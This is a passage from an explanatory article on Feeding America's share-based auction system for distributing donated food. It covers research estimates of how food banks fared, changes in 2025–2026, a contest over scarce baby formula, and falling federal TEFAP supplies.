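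A lack of appeals is weak evidence of fairness, since a struggling food bank might not have thought an appeal worthwhile. There is more direct evidence in the published study, where small food banks acquired 72 percent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutritional value.

Altmann estimates that 87.9 percent of food banks are better off than under the queue, and finds none that is worse off by a statistically significant amount. The roughly 12 percent that often do worse tend to have below-average Goal Factors, and seem to have benefited from the queue by taking almost anything that others refused. Overall, a food bank's Goal Factor has little relationship to its gain, so the change does not appear to have particularly helped or harmed small food banks. Altmann's estimates leave out food banks that won fewer than 50 loads. These took only 6 percent of the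 food, but they may include some of those the directors worried about most.

The estimates also suggest that an extra share is worth up to four times as much to some food banks as to others, and the Goal Factor explains little of the difference. Altmann attributes this partly to local supplies that the share formula does not measure. If these values can be compared across food banks, moving shares to those with few other donors would do more good.

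### The auctions in 2025 and 2026

Feeding America has since removed produce from the auctions, because it can spoil while food banks bid and arrange transport. In late 2025, the system still held two auctions a day for other food and returned shares daily, according to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution*.

A food bank in Columbia, Missouri, won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but was outbid the same day for the baby formula it wanted more. Formula was scarce because a government shutdown had disrupted programmes that usually provide it, as KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) explains. A New York food bank won the formula for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank's entire balance. The New York food bank's clients may have needed formula more, or it may have had more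 shares to spend.

Food banks are also losing supplies from outside the auctions. Feeding America says food from TEFAP, a federal emergency food programme, has fallen by 30 percent in recent years, and has projected a further 25 percent drop for fiscal 2026. During the financial crisis of 2008, when demand rose and donations fell, the average price of a pound of food in the auctions rose to 0.4 shares, compared with a longer-run average of 0.29. A similar shortage could raise prices again and change which food banks get which loads, but the number of loads would still depend on donors.
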